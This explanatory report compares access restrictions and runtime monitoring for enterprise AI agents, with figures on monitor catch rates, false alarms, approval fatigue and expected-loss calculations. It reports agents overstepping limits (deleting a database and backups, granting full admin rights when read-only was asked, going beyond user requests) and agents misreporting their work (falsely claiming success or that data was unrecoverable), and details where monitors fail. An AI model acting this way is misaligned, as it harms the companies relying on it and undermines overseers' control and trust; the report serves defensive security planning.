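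A company could get a better estimate from its own systems by restricting a randomly chosen half of its agents first. Counting real breaches would take too long, because a company with 40 agents averaging 0.05 incidents a year each would expect only one incident a year in each half even if the restrictions did nothing. It could instead send harmless test injections to both halves and compare how many of the injections reach data they shouldn't. This would measure protection against attacks similar to the test injections, but not against new kinds of attack.

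### Misused permissions and workarounds

An agent can do harm with access that it legitimately needs. In June 2026 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts (cited in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026). A bot that helps locked-out users may need the power to restore access, and an attacker can pretend to be a locked-out account owner.

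Several permitted steps can also be harmful in combination. A fraudster might ask the support agent to change a delivery address and then to resend a lost parcel. Each request is routine, so a gateway that examines them one at a time would allow both. Access restrictions can still limit the damage if the company caps the value of replacement parcels, or forbids the agent to send one within a week of an address change. Temporal logic is good at expressing rules about sequences like this, but someone has to think of the rules first.

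Agents also tend to keep permissions they no longer need, such as access to the returns system that a team gave them for a busy season. In the survey that Zorz describes, most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, which put it last. One answer is to make every permission expire after, say, 90 days unless someone renews it. Nobody notices a permission that should have ended, but if an agent loses access to the returns system while it still needs it, the agent will fail visibly and somebody will ask for the access back. Renewals must involve an actual check, or employees will approve them all out of habit.

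Restrictions protect only the agents they cover. ROPE stopped roughly 93% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded in the fixed attack in the table. A defence that effective would stop about 65% of successful attacks across a company if it covered the agents that account for 70% of them, and about 84% if it covered the agents that account for 90%. Finding unregistered agents may therefore help more than replacing a good defence with a slightly better one.

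Tight limits can push employees towards unapproved tools, which the organisation's controls don't cover. If the official support agent refuses half of its tasks, an employee may paste a customer's email and order history into a public chatbot to get a reply written. The share of breached organisations with an incident involving such tools more than doubled in a year, and those breaches cost $5.39 million on average, according to ComplexDiscovery. This doesn't show that restrictions caused the increase, because employees were also using more AI and 60% of the organisations didn't report any access controls on their AI models and data.

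The risk that people will work around access limits is a good reason to count refusals as well as blocked attacks. If employees keep requesting the same exception and the security team keeps granting it, the limit is probably too tight. The team can make that permission standard for the tickets that need it and leave the other limits in place, which is better than letting people find their own workarounds.

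## How much does runtime monitoring reduce the risk?

In most tests, the better monitors caught 83% to 95% of AI agents' harmful behaviour. But one of them missed 81% of the risky actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks. False alarms can also outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. There is very little evidence from live systems. In the best comparison, Anthropic examined suspicious coding sessions and found serious unrequested harm less than half as often with an automatic monitor as with human approval.

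### Where monitors sit

A company can put a monitor at several points in the customer-support agent's work:

| Monitor | What it checks | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Emails, documents and tool results, before the model reads them | Remove or label an email with hidden instructions |
| Check on tool calls | Each action the model requests, before the software executes it | Block a lookup of another customer's order |
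| Human confirmation | Selected actions, before they happen | Let an employee refuse a $900 refund |
| Output classifier | The reply, before it goes out | Hold a reply that contains a stranger's address |
| Anomaly detection | Logs of past actions | Alert staff to 400 lookups in an hour instead of the usual 30 |
| Automatic shutdown | Alarms from the other monitors | Suspend the agent and its account |

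A monitor that blocks harmful actions before they take effect makes incidents less frequent. Anomaly detection usually works on actions that have already happened, so it can't prevent the first harmful action, but it can make the incident less severe if a person or an automatic shutdown then stops the agent. In the earlier example, a payments agent sent $5,000 to a criminal 200 times. Stopping it after ten payments would cut the loss from $1 million to $50,000. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the database and its backups in a single call, so stopping it a second later would not have reduced the damage.

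The same software can therefore prevent harm or only report it, depending on whether the company lets it block agents' actions. Gartner's *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025) calls software that tracks these actions for later follow-up "monitors" and software that adjusts or blocks them "protectors".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one working combination in detail. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most of its requests for approval. An input classifier scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. The warning doesn't block anything, so its effect depends on the model, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with warnings. A second classifier checks each risky action before it happens. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the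 documents the agent has read or the agent's own explanations, so text in those can't persuade it to approve an action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software hands control to a person. If nobody is there, it ends the process.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose a company's agents carry out one million actions a day, and ten of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones raises about 10,000 alarms, of which 9.5 are real. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is worth anyone's time, although the monitor sounds very accurate. In general,

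share of alarms that are real = rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, r is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it flags. When harm is this rare, f matters far more than r. Raising r from 95% to 100% would add half a real alarm a day, while lowering f from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false ones.

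The table keeps r at 95% and assumes that an analyst needs five minutes per alarm and works eight hours a day:

| False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Analysts needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 104 |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 0.24% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 110 | 9% | 1 |
| 0.001% | 20 | 49% | Less than 1 |

Few companies would hire 104 people to find nine or ten harmful actions a day. Even if they did, those people would see so many false alarms that they might well dismiss the real ones.

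False alarms are much less of a problem when blocking is automatic. At a 1% false-alarm rate, each real alarm comes with about 1,050 false ones, so blocking is worthwhile if one harmful action would cost more than 1,050 wrong blocks. If a wrong block costs ten cents because the agent simply tries another way, the harmful action would have to cost more than about $105. If an employee has to take over a ticket after each wrong block, at $10 a time, that threshold rises to about $10,500.

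False alarms also add up over a task. If the support agent takes ten actions per ticket and false alarms are independent, a 1% rate interrupts nearly 10% of tickets. Shutting the agent down at every alarm would be worse, because it would stop about once every 100 actions. Stopping it only after three blocks in a row, as Anthropic does, makes false shutdowns much rarer. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a run of three would start at about one action in 16 million if false alarms were independent. In practice they aren't, because a wrongly blocked agent is likely to try something similar next.

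A monitor's operator can usually lower the false-alarm rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful behavior. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the risk of false alarms and the risk of misses separately. In auto mode's classifier, for example, a fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. A slower second stage, which rechecks only the flagged calls, cut this to 0.4%, but the share of harmful actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

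### How much monitors catch

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested several monitors on recorded runs of coding agents. They had language models write the runs from 127 incident patterns, such as an agent that copies passwords to an outside address. Each harmful run has a harmless counterpart that does the same task properly. The monitors judged one step at a time, before it took effect. The main test used 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs, based on patterns that the researchers had kept out of development:

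| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Language model (o4-mini) | 88% | 0.9% |
| 847 text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Rules first, language model for unclear cases | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| 23 kinds of behavioural limit | 24.1% | 25.0% |

The rules did badly because they match the form of a command, and harmless code contains many of the same commands. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a similar problem with formal monitors, which check recorded runs against precisely written properties. These monitors caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

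Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's alarms would be real if 8.1% of runs were harmful, as in their larger collection. That rate would be high for a company's agents. If one run in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 2% of GPT-4.1-mini's alarms would be real, compared with about 9% of o4-mini's.

Even these results may be too favourable. On a larger development set, GPT-4.1-mini caught only 62% of harmful runs and flagged 36.4% of harmless ones, which was more than the rules flagged. Felicia and colleagues think this set was unfairly hard for the language model, because the harmless runs in it came from the same templates as the rules. They may be right, but a company can't know in advance which set its own agents will resemble. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones could do better.

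Anthropic tested its classifier on real actions that its agent had attempted. The classifier missed 17% of 52 harmful actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that someone noticed, and the unnoticed ones may be harder to catch. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't permit an agent to overwrite the project's history.

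This weakness probably explains much of the 81% miss rate that Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports from an outside test. The testers deliberately chose 128 scenarios in which the user's permission was ambiguous, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Companies still shouldn't dismiss it, because real requests are often vague.

Language models aren't always the best monitors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that wrongly report success, much as Replit's agent wrongly reported that the deleted data was unrecoverable. When each monitor could flag 10% of runs, a small statistical classifier caught 72% of the false reports, while the best language model caught 13%. The classifier also took about a millisecond per check instead of four seconds, but half of its alarms were false.

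*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of prompt injection against agents with and without automatic review, which Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. OpenAI's own reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, a reduction of about 70%. The newest Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without automatic review, so the test can't show how much protection auto mode added. Injection filters are likely to do much worse against attackers who adapt to them, as the tool checks did in Wang and colleagues' 2026 replications.

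Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety software had already flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for whether the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

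That suggests a reduction of about 60%, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. Auto mode's percentage could also be misleadingly low if the safety software flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked something dangerous, because those sessions would count as harmless. Anthropic has an interest in a favorable result because it sells the product, although it also published the unflattering 17%.

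### Catching harm in time

An alarm raised after all the records have been stolen mainly helps investigators, so Felicia and colleagues measured when each monitor raised its first alarm. Of the harmful runs that GPT-4.1-mini caught, it flagged 89% no more than three steps after the first harmful step. The rules did so for 23% of the runs they caught, about the same as choosing a step at random. On average, the rules raised the alarm five steps before the first harmful step, so many of their apparent catches were false alarms that happened to occur in harmful runs.

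Whether stopping an attack after three steps is soon enough can depend on how quickly it does harm. If a hijacked support agent would leak one customer's address per step for 20 steps, stopping it after the third protects 17 customers. If it deletes the order database in one step, only blocking that step helps. On the larger and harder set, only 34% of GPT-4.1-mini's detections came at the first harmful step or the one after it, while 91% came within ten steps. Detection was slower for data theft and for agents that gave themselves extra permissions than for destructive actions. It was also slower in longer runs, and the test runs had no more than 20 steps, while a coding agent in a real company may take hundreds.

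Without automatic monitoring, failures often take much longer to notice. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a live agent system in which people took between 13 hours and 60 days to notice past failures. The system's new monitor runs once a day, so it should find any failure it can recognise within 24 hours. That would shorten a slow leak but would not stop a deletion.

*Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers an assessment in which 38% of the agents could complete irreversible actions before any monitor could plausibly raise an alarm. Another 37% kept good logs but had poor defences, so their owners would be able to explain damage afterwards but would not have prevented it.

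### When people approve everything

Human confirmation is a weaker monitor than it looks because people stop reading the prompts, even though they can understand the situation and refuse. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also ran an experiment.

In one study, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent in a practice environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the agent's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

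Human review would have added almost nothing to the classifier in this test. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Careful staff should do better, because an engineer working on a company's live database has more to lose than the testers did.

People did better in Yan's 2026 study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Yan's figures imply that about 40% of these excessive actions went ahead when participants approved each action separately, and about 60% when participants first set standing rules. Participants who set rules mostly chose "ask me", then said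 yes when the agent asked.

One likely reason for the better result is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwelcome. People who have just refused one request will probably read the next. But if ten actions in a million are harmful, a reviewer could approve requests for months without seeing a harmful one.

More review can therefore make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges 25 actions perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When software sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, so 64% is not a suitable target. Results from Anthropic's testers do suggest that attention declines in roughly this way, although the testers were far from perfect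 even at the start.

Approval prompts can fail to prevent mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched off approval or approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. An employee is much more likely to catch a mistake if the prompt displays "delete 1,206 customer records" than if it displays a line of code.

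Large vendors have begun to ask people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses the riskiest tasks. It also cites Microsoft's advice to send people only the high-impact or uncertain actions. For the support agent, that could mean asking an employee about refunds above $200 and changes of address, perhaps 20 times a day, and leaving the rest to software. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

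### Few companies can stop an agent automatically

In Salt Labs' survey, only 17.5% of respondents could automatically stop an agent misbehaving in production, according to ITPro. Most of the others would have to intervene by hand or take the whole application offline. In the EMA survey, 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, Mascellino reports. Another 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Respondents assessed themselves, and some have probably never tested their shutdown, so the true shares may be lower.

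Automatic blocking is rarer still. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 11% of respondents automatically block an agent's action when it exceeds its scope, 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry. A log entry doesn't stop the action, and approval may not prevent much if employees respond to requests the way Anthropic's testers did.

Companies also struggle to trace what their agents do. In Salt Labs' survey, only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace all their agents, and more than 60% would need hours or days to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before. Companies may not realise how limited their tracing is. In the survey Zorz describes, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

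Poor records lengthen incidents even without an attacker. A network administrator quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) described a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential. Finding the cause "took forever" because the company had almost no logs for non-human accounts. In the EMA survey, seven of the 202 organisations usually first learned of an agent's out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner.

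### What monitoring covers that access limits don't

The strongest reason to monitor agents is that they can do harm with access they legitimately need. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control. A permission to grant roles may allow both, but auto mode compared the action with the request and blocked it. A monitor could also detect that the support agent had sent 30 replacement parcels to one address in a week, even though each parcel was within the rules.

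Monitoring may also interfere less with ordinary work. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of real tool calls, while CaMeL more than halved the share of tasks completed in Ma and colleagues' test. This comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things. Even a low rate of wrong blocks can add up over a session. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as a sign that auto mode is useful. But if a session has 25 actions and each has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, false alarms alone would affect nearly 10% of sessions.

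Access limits also don't cover agents that the company doesn't know about. In the Token Security survey, these were most often in internal automation or scripts. A classifier built into the official support agent won't find them, so the security team needs to check network traffic, cloud accounts and bills from AI providers, where an unregistered agent is likely to leave traces.

Monitoring also supplies the incident counts that a company needs for its own forecast. But a lack of alarms is hard to interpret, because the system may have had no failures or the monitor may have missed them. The monitor in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* raised no alarms in its first 12 days of live operation, so its developers couldn't calculate what share of its alarms were real.

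A company can estimate what share of incidents its monitor catches by planting harmless test events, such as a fake customer record that the support agent has no reason to open, and counting how many the monitor detects. If it detects 30 out of 40, the company can assume that it catches roughly 75% of similar incidents and correct its forecast. In the earlier forecasting example, this correction would raise the estimate from 0.43 to 0.48 incidents a year.

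## Which controls should come first?

Inexpensive access limits on the most exposed agents are usually a sound place to start, though no single order suits every company. In the worked example later in this section, restricting access saves more money in total, while monitoring saves more per dollar spent, and modest changes to the assumptions reverse the result. Official guidance doesn't rank controls, and security teams' existing scoring methods give monitoring little or no credit, so neither can show which control should come first. A company with exposed cloud services or faulty plug-ins may do better to fix those before buying anything specific to AI.

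### What security teams put first

In the survey for Token Security, 29% of respondents named risk management as their priority, 28% named monitoring and 19% named permission control. The Cloud Security Alliance presents these priorities as a response to incidents, but only 65% of the 418 respondents had reported one, and nothing in the published results suggests that the others skipped the question. SecurityBrief UK describes the question only as one about where respondents are focusing their security efforts.

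The one-point difference between risk management and monitoring is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. The nine-point gap between monitoring and permission control is larger than chance would usually produce, although the respondents weren't a random sample. "Risk management" isn't a control, and someone who chose it may have meant deciding which permissions to remove.

Which control to fund next is also a different question from which control matters more. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations already review agents' permissions, while 59% monitor their agents only periodically. A team that has just finished a permission review could sensibly fund monitoring next. The last-place result for permission control is a little more credible because Token Security, which sells access management, had no obvious reason to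 want it.

Many teams seem to choose controls before they have assessed their risks. *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report*, by the security vendor Akto, found that 60% of organisations had not formally assessed the risks of their agents or other AI in the previous 12 months. It also found that security leaders' top investments for 2026 were policy guardrails, runtime enforcement and monitoring of AI traffic.

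News about AI may also influence security budgets more than a company's own incidents do. Of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 study, 64% planned to spend more on security after their breach. In a follow-up survey, 85% planned to do so after learning what the most advanced AI models can do in cyberattacks. Their concern is mainly about attackers' tools, so the extra money may do little to protect their own AI agents.

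### What the guidance puts first

The joint guidance from CISA and its allies, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, contains more than a hundred recommendations and doesn't rank them, but it discusses privilege risks first. Its list of things to do before introducing agents includes strong authentication, least privilege and credentials that expire when a job ends. Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection come mainly in the later part on operating agents. The summary by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also lists privilege controls first and continuous monitoring second.

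The order of the list is largely chronological, since a company has to give an agent permissions before there is anything to monitor, so it gives little reason to put access first. The agencies' conclusion also calls rigorous monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", which doesn't help a team choose if it can implement only half of the list.

The agencies are clearer about when to use an agent in the first place. They advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to consider whether a simpler solution would do. In the support example, ordinary software could look up delivery dates by order number, and the agent could handle only questions that require no customer data. This would remove the agent's access to customer data, one of the three conditions for data theft, and would probably cost less than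 a monitoring product.

Industry standards don't settle the order either. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, publishes a Top 10 for agentic applications that starts with goal hijacking, tool misuse, and the abuse of identity and privileges. But the list ranks risks rather than controls, and the biggest risk isn't necessarily the cheapest to reduce. NIST, the US standards institute, adapts its general catalogue of security controls to AI in sets called overlays, and AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. The overlays and AIUC-1 can help a company check for missing controls, but which control to fund first depends on the company's own costs and losses.

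Some companies sort their AI projects by risk before choosing controls, rather than using one order for all of them. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the bank Bradesco does this. Bradesco uses a classification tree to assign each project a risk level and a set of controls, based on whether the project involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Under such a scheme, a tool that summarises public reports overnight might need only logging, while the support agent would need strict limits from its first day.

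Sorting has to be quick to be useful. According to executive interviews reported by Markovic, some organisations still apply reviews designed for six-month projects to work that takes days. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and the security team has no say in which controls they use.

### Ranking by severity score

Security teams usually rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the part of the score that measures how easy an attack is multiplies four factors:

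E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV depends on how close the attacker has to get, AC on how complex the attack is, PR on what privileges the attacker needs, and UI on whether a user has to do something. Each factor is larger when the attack is easier, and E can't exceed about 3.9. The full score adds a number for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

A team that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first will deal with some serious ones, but the score doesn't account for how many attackers are likely to try or what the data is worth to the company. Scorers can also disagree, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did about EchoLeak. Many failures of AI agents involve no flaw that anyone would score. For example, Replit's agent used write access that its developers had given it to delete the database.

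Different attacks on AI systems also often get the same score. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) scored 15 kinds of attack on a hospital's AI assistant, and 13 of them got exactly 7.5. Most of the attacks work over a network, are easy to carry out and require no privileges, and they assumed that each attack seriously harms only one of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They regard the scores mainly as a way to compare controls, and warn that equal scores don't mean equal risks. A hospital that could address only three of the 13 attacks would need another way to choose them.

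OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on CVSS by accounting for features that make agents more dangerous, such as autonomy and access to tools. It could therefore give the same flaw a higher score in an agent than in a plain chatbot. But the score still measures severity, and a flaw that scores 8 doesn't cost twice as much as one that scores 4, so a team can't divide scores by the price of a control to find the best value.

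### Ranking by attack path

Nagaraja and Bahsi go further than scoring single flaws. They draw a tree with an attacker's goal at the top, such as leaking patient records, and the steps towards it underneath. Each step gets a CVSS value for how easy it is. Where the attacker can choose between steps, the easiest one counts. Where the attacker needs several, the hardest one counts. A path consists of a way in followed by the attack itself, so

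E of the path = the smaller of E(easiest way in) and E(attack)

In the path for prompt injection, the attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, for example by hijacking a clinician's computer, and then supplies the malicious text. Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four packages of controls, with costs on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Controls added | E of the path | Score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
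| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Tie user sessions to approved devices | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Make all five ways in harder | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2 to 3 |
| Clean up and separate the text that reaches the model | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1 to 3 |
| Make all five ways in harder and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2 to 4 |

The table shows that once the entry points are secure enough, spending more on human approval doesn't lower the score any further. Nagaraja and Bahsi still see value in human approval as a safeguard for clinical decisions.

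The method can't handle a dollar budget, because its cost levels rank effort and disruption. Nagaraja and Bahsi also compared only four preset packages and didn't search for the best combination. The method scores the effects of controls coarsely. For example, cleaning up the text changes an attack's complexity from "low" to "high", and the score would be the same whether this stopped 20% of injections or 95%.

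The biggest problem with using the score to choose between access and monitoring is that it excludes monitoring and differences in impact. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave out logging and anomaly alerts because these don't make an individual attack harder, although they acknowledge that such controls reduce losses. No evidence about monitoring, however strong, could therefore move it to the top of their ranking. They also hold impact constant when they compare packages. Limiting the support agent to one customer's orders would get little credit as a result, because its main benefit is that a successful attack exposes less.

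The result also depends on who can reach the model. A stranger can email the support agent without hijacking anything. Securing the hospital's five ways in would leave that route open, so the path would be as easy as the attack itself. Cleaning up the text would lower the support agent's score, but not the score of a hospital that had already secured the ways in.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly match defences to attackers. The defences they list against someone who plants text in emails or documents are lists of approved sources, isolation of untrusted text, and least privilege. They list rate limits and anomaly detection against someone who sends many queries and learns from the answers. A company that expects the first kind of attacker has more reason to begin with access controls.

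### Ranking by expected loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) estimates losses in money. It splits expected loss into frequency and magnitude, and frequency into how often threats occur and how likely each one is to cause a loss. This lets us compare very different controls by how much they reduce expected loss. A limit on order lookups lowers both the chance that an injection succeeds and the damage if it does, while an alarm mainly lowers the damage.

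FAIR's weakness is that it requires numbers that usually don't exist. The effects in the following example are therefore assumptions, and a company would have to replace them with its own estimates.

The company from the earlier examples expects 0.43 incidents a year with a mean loss of $616,000, which gives an expected annual loss of about $264,000. Suppose access restriction costs $120,000 a year and halves both the frequency and the mean severity of incidents. This leaves 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the original loss, so it reduces the expected annual loss by $198,000. Suppose monitoring costs $60,000 a year and cuts frequency by 10% and mean severity by 40%. This leaves 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of the original loss, a reduction of about $121,000.

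| Controls | Yearly cost | Expected loss left | Saving | Saving minus cost | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | $120,000 | $66,000 | $198,000 | $78,000 | 1.65 |
| Monitoring | $60,000 | $143,000 | $121,000 | $61,000 | 2.0 |
| Both | $180,000 | $36,000 | $228,000 | $48,000 | 1.27 |

Access restriction has the highest net saving, but monitoring saves the most per dollar. If the company has $120,000 and nothing better to spend it on, it should restrict access. That costs $60,000 more than monitoring and saves another $77,000, or about $1.28 per extra dollar. If another security project would save more than $1.28 per dollar, the company should buy monitoring and that project instead. With a budget of $100,000, it can't afford access restriction.

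After buying either control, the company would lose money by adding the other. Once access restriction has reduced the expected loss to $66,000, monitoring would cost $60,000 and save only about $30,000. Once monitoring has reduced the expected loss to $143,000, access restriction would cost $120,000 and save about $107,000.

These figures assume that the second control removes the same percentage of the remaining loss as it would have removed on its own. The actual percentage could be lower, since Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that separate defences rarely combine well. It could also be higher, because the incidents that remain after a company restricts access mostly involve permitted actions, which access limits can't stop and monitoring might. But monitoring would have to remove 91% of the remaining loss to pay for itself, which is more than anyone should count on. Restricting access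 after adding monitoring comes closer to paying for itself, since it would have to remove 84% and the example assumes 75%.

### What would reverse the order

The table shows how far each assumption would have to move, with the others unchanged, for monitoring to win on net saving as well:

| Assumption | Value in the example | Monitoring wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss without controls | $264,000 | Below about $207,000 |
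| Yearly cost of access restriction | $120,000 | Above about $137,000 |
| Yearly cost of monitoring | $60,000 | Below about $43,000 |
| Cut in frequency and in severity from access restriction | 50% each | Below about 44% each |
| Cut in severity from monitoring | 40% | Above about 47% |

All of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The evidence on access restriction isn't precise enough to distinguish a 50% reduction from a 44% one, and neither is the evidence on monitoring. So the example doesn't show that access restriction is better.

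The company's incident record alone can change which control should come first. If the company had recorded no incidents in three years, instead of one incident, the earlier forecasting method would give 0.29 incidents a year and an expected loss of $176,000. Monitoring would then save a net $21,000 and access restriction $12,000. With three incidents, the expected loss would be $440,000, and access restriction would save a net $210,000 and monitoring $142,000. If the expected loss were below about $130,000, neither control would pay for itself.

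The cost of each control should include lost work. Access restriction would rank below monitoring if it cost an extra $17,000 a year. If each ticket that an employee has to take over from the agent costs $10, it would take 1,700 tickets a year, or fewer than five a day, to add that much. The 160 extra tickets a day under ROPE, the data-tracking design described earlier, would cost $584,000 a year, more than twice the company's total expected loss from incidents. Limiting lookups to the logged-in customer's orders would interrupt much less work, so "access restriction" is too broad a category to approve or reject as a whole.

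Monitoring also has hidden costs, because someone has to read the alarms. The price in the example is realistic only if the company has far fewer than the million actions a day assumed earlier, uses a much more accurate monitor, or uses software that blocks actions without human review.

### When very large losses justify both

Buying both controls makes sense on expected loss alone if the worst incidents are expensive enough. The mean of $616,000 assumes that the spread of losses, σ, is 1.5. The earlier data on smaller companies suggest a σ of about 2, which would raise the expected annual loss to about $630,000. Access restriction would then save a net $355,000. Adding monitoring would save a further $73,000 and cost $60,000, so it would still pay for itself.

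In this example, monitoring is worth adding to access restriction once the expected loss without any controls exceeds about $520,000 a year. At 0.43 incidents a year, that loss corresponds to a σ of about 1.9.

A company may also care about the chance of one ruinous loss, which an average can hide. The next table gives the yearly chance of an incident costing more than $5 million, assuming that each control shrinks every loss by the same percentage:

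| Controls | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 150 | 1 in 43 |
| Monitoring | 1 in 400 | 1 in 83 |
| Access restriction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 185 |
| Both | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 380 |

With the smaller spread, fear of a huge loss is a weak reason to buy both controls. Adding monitoring to access restriction would cost about $30,000 a year more than it saved and lower the yearly chance of a $5 million incident by about 1 in 1,500. The company would in effect pay $44 million to avoid each such incident, on top of the losses already counted. That would make sense only if such a loss would also destroy a business worth at least that much.

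The assumption that monitoring cuts the severity of every incident by the same percentage is doubtful, because the worst incidents may be the fastest, as at PocketOS. If monitoring had no effect on the costliest 5% of incidents and cut the severity of the rest by 40%, its saving in the $264,000 example would fall from $121,000 to about $80,000, leaving only $20,000 after its cost.

Some access limits directly reduce the worst-case loss. Keeping backups in an account the agent can't access limits the damage from a deletion, and a daily cap on payments limits losses from fraud. A company worried about ruin should probably put these in place before either of the larger programmes.

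### Access, monitoring or ordinary security?

The best argument for starting with access controls is that some harm is done before anyone can respond, and the company can't retrieve data once it has left. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity suggests that companies could tighten access considerably.

Monitoring also works better when access limits are already in place. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an invented purchasing agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account carried out every action. In another invented example, an agent that installs software updates can write to almost any file, and it deletes the firewall's logs when a malicious insider asks it to. The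 centre therefore advises companies to give agents no write access to logs, because the logs may otherwise be too unreliable to monitor.

The argument for monitoring first is that a company can't restrict agents it doesn't know about or understand. Even with a known agent, the security team often has to guess which permissions it uses, and a wrong guess stops work. After a few weeks of logging, the team would have evidence of which permissions the agent uses.

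In the worked example, delaying access restrictions by four weeks would forgo about $15,000 of savings. The delay is worthwhile if the logs help the company avoid limits that would have sent more than 1,500 tickets to staff. This supports a short period of logging before the company sets detailed limits, but it doesn't justify leaving an agent with a manager's account or access to payroll in the meantime.

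Slow responses are another reason to start with monitoring. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 58% of respondents said detection and response take five hours or longer. For a slow leak, cutting five hours to five minutes could prevent most of the damage. IBM also reports that breaches cost almost $2 million less at companies using AI and automation in their security operations. This is weaker evidence, because such companies probably differ in other ways, the figure covers breaches of every kind, and IBM sells security software.

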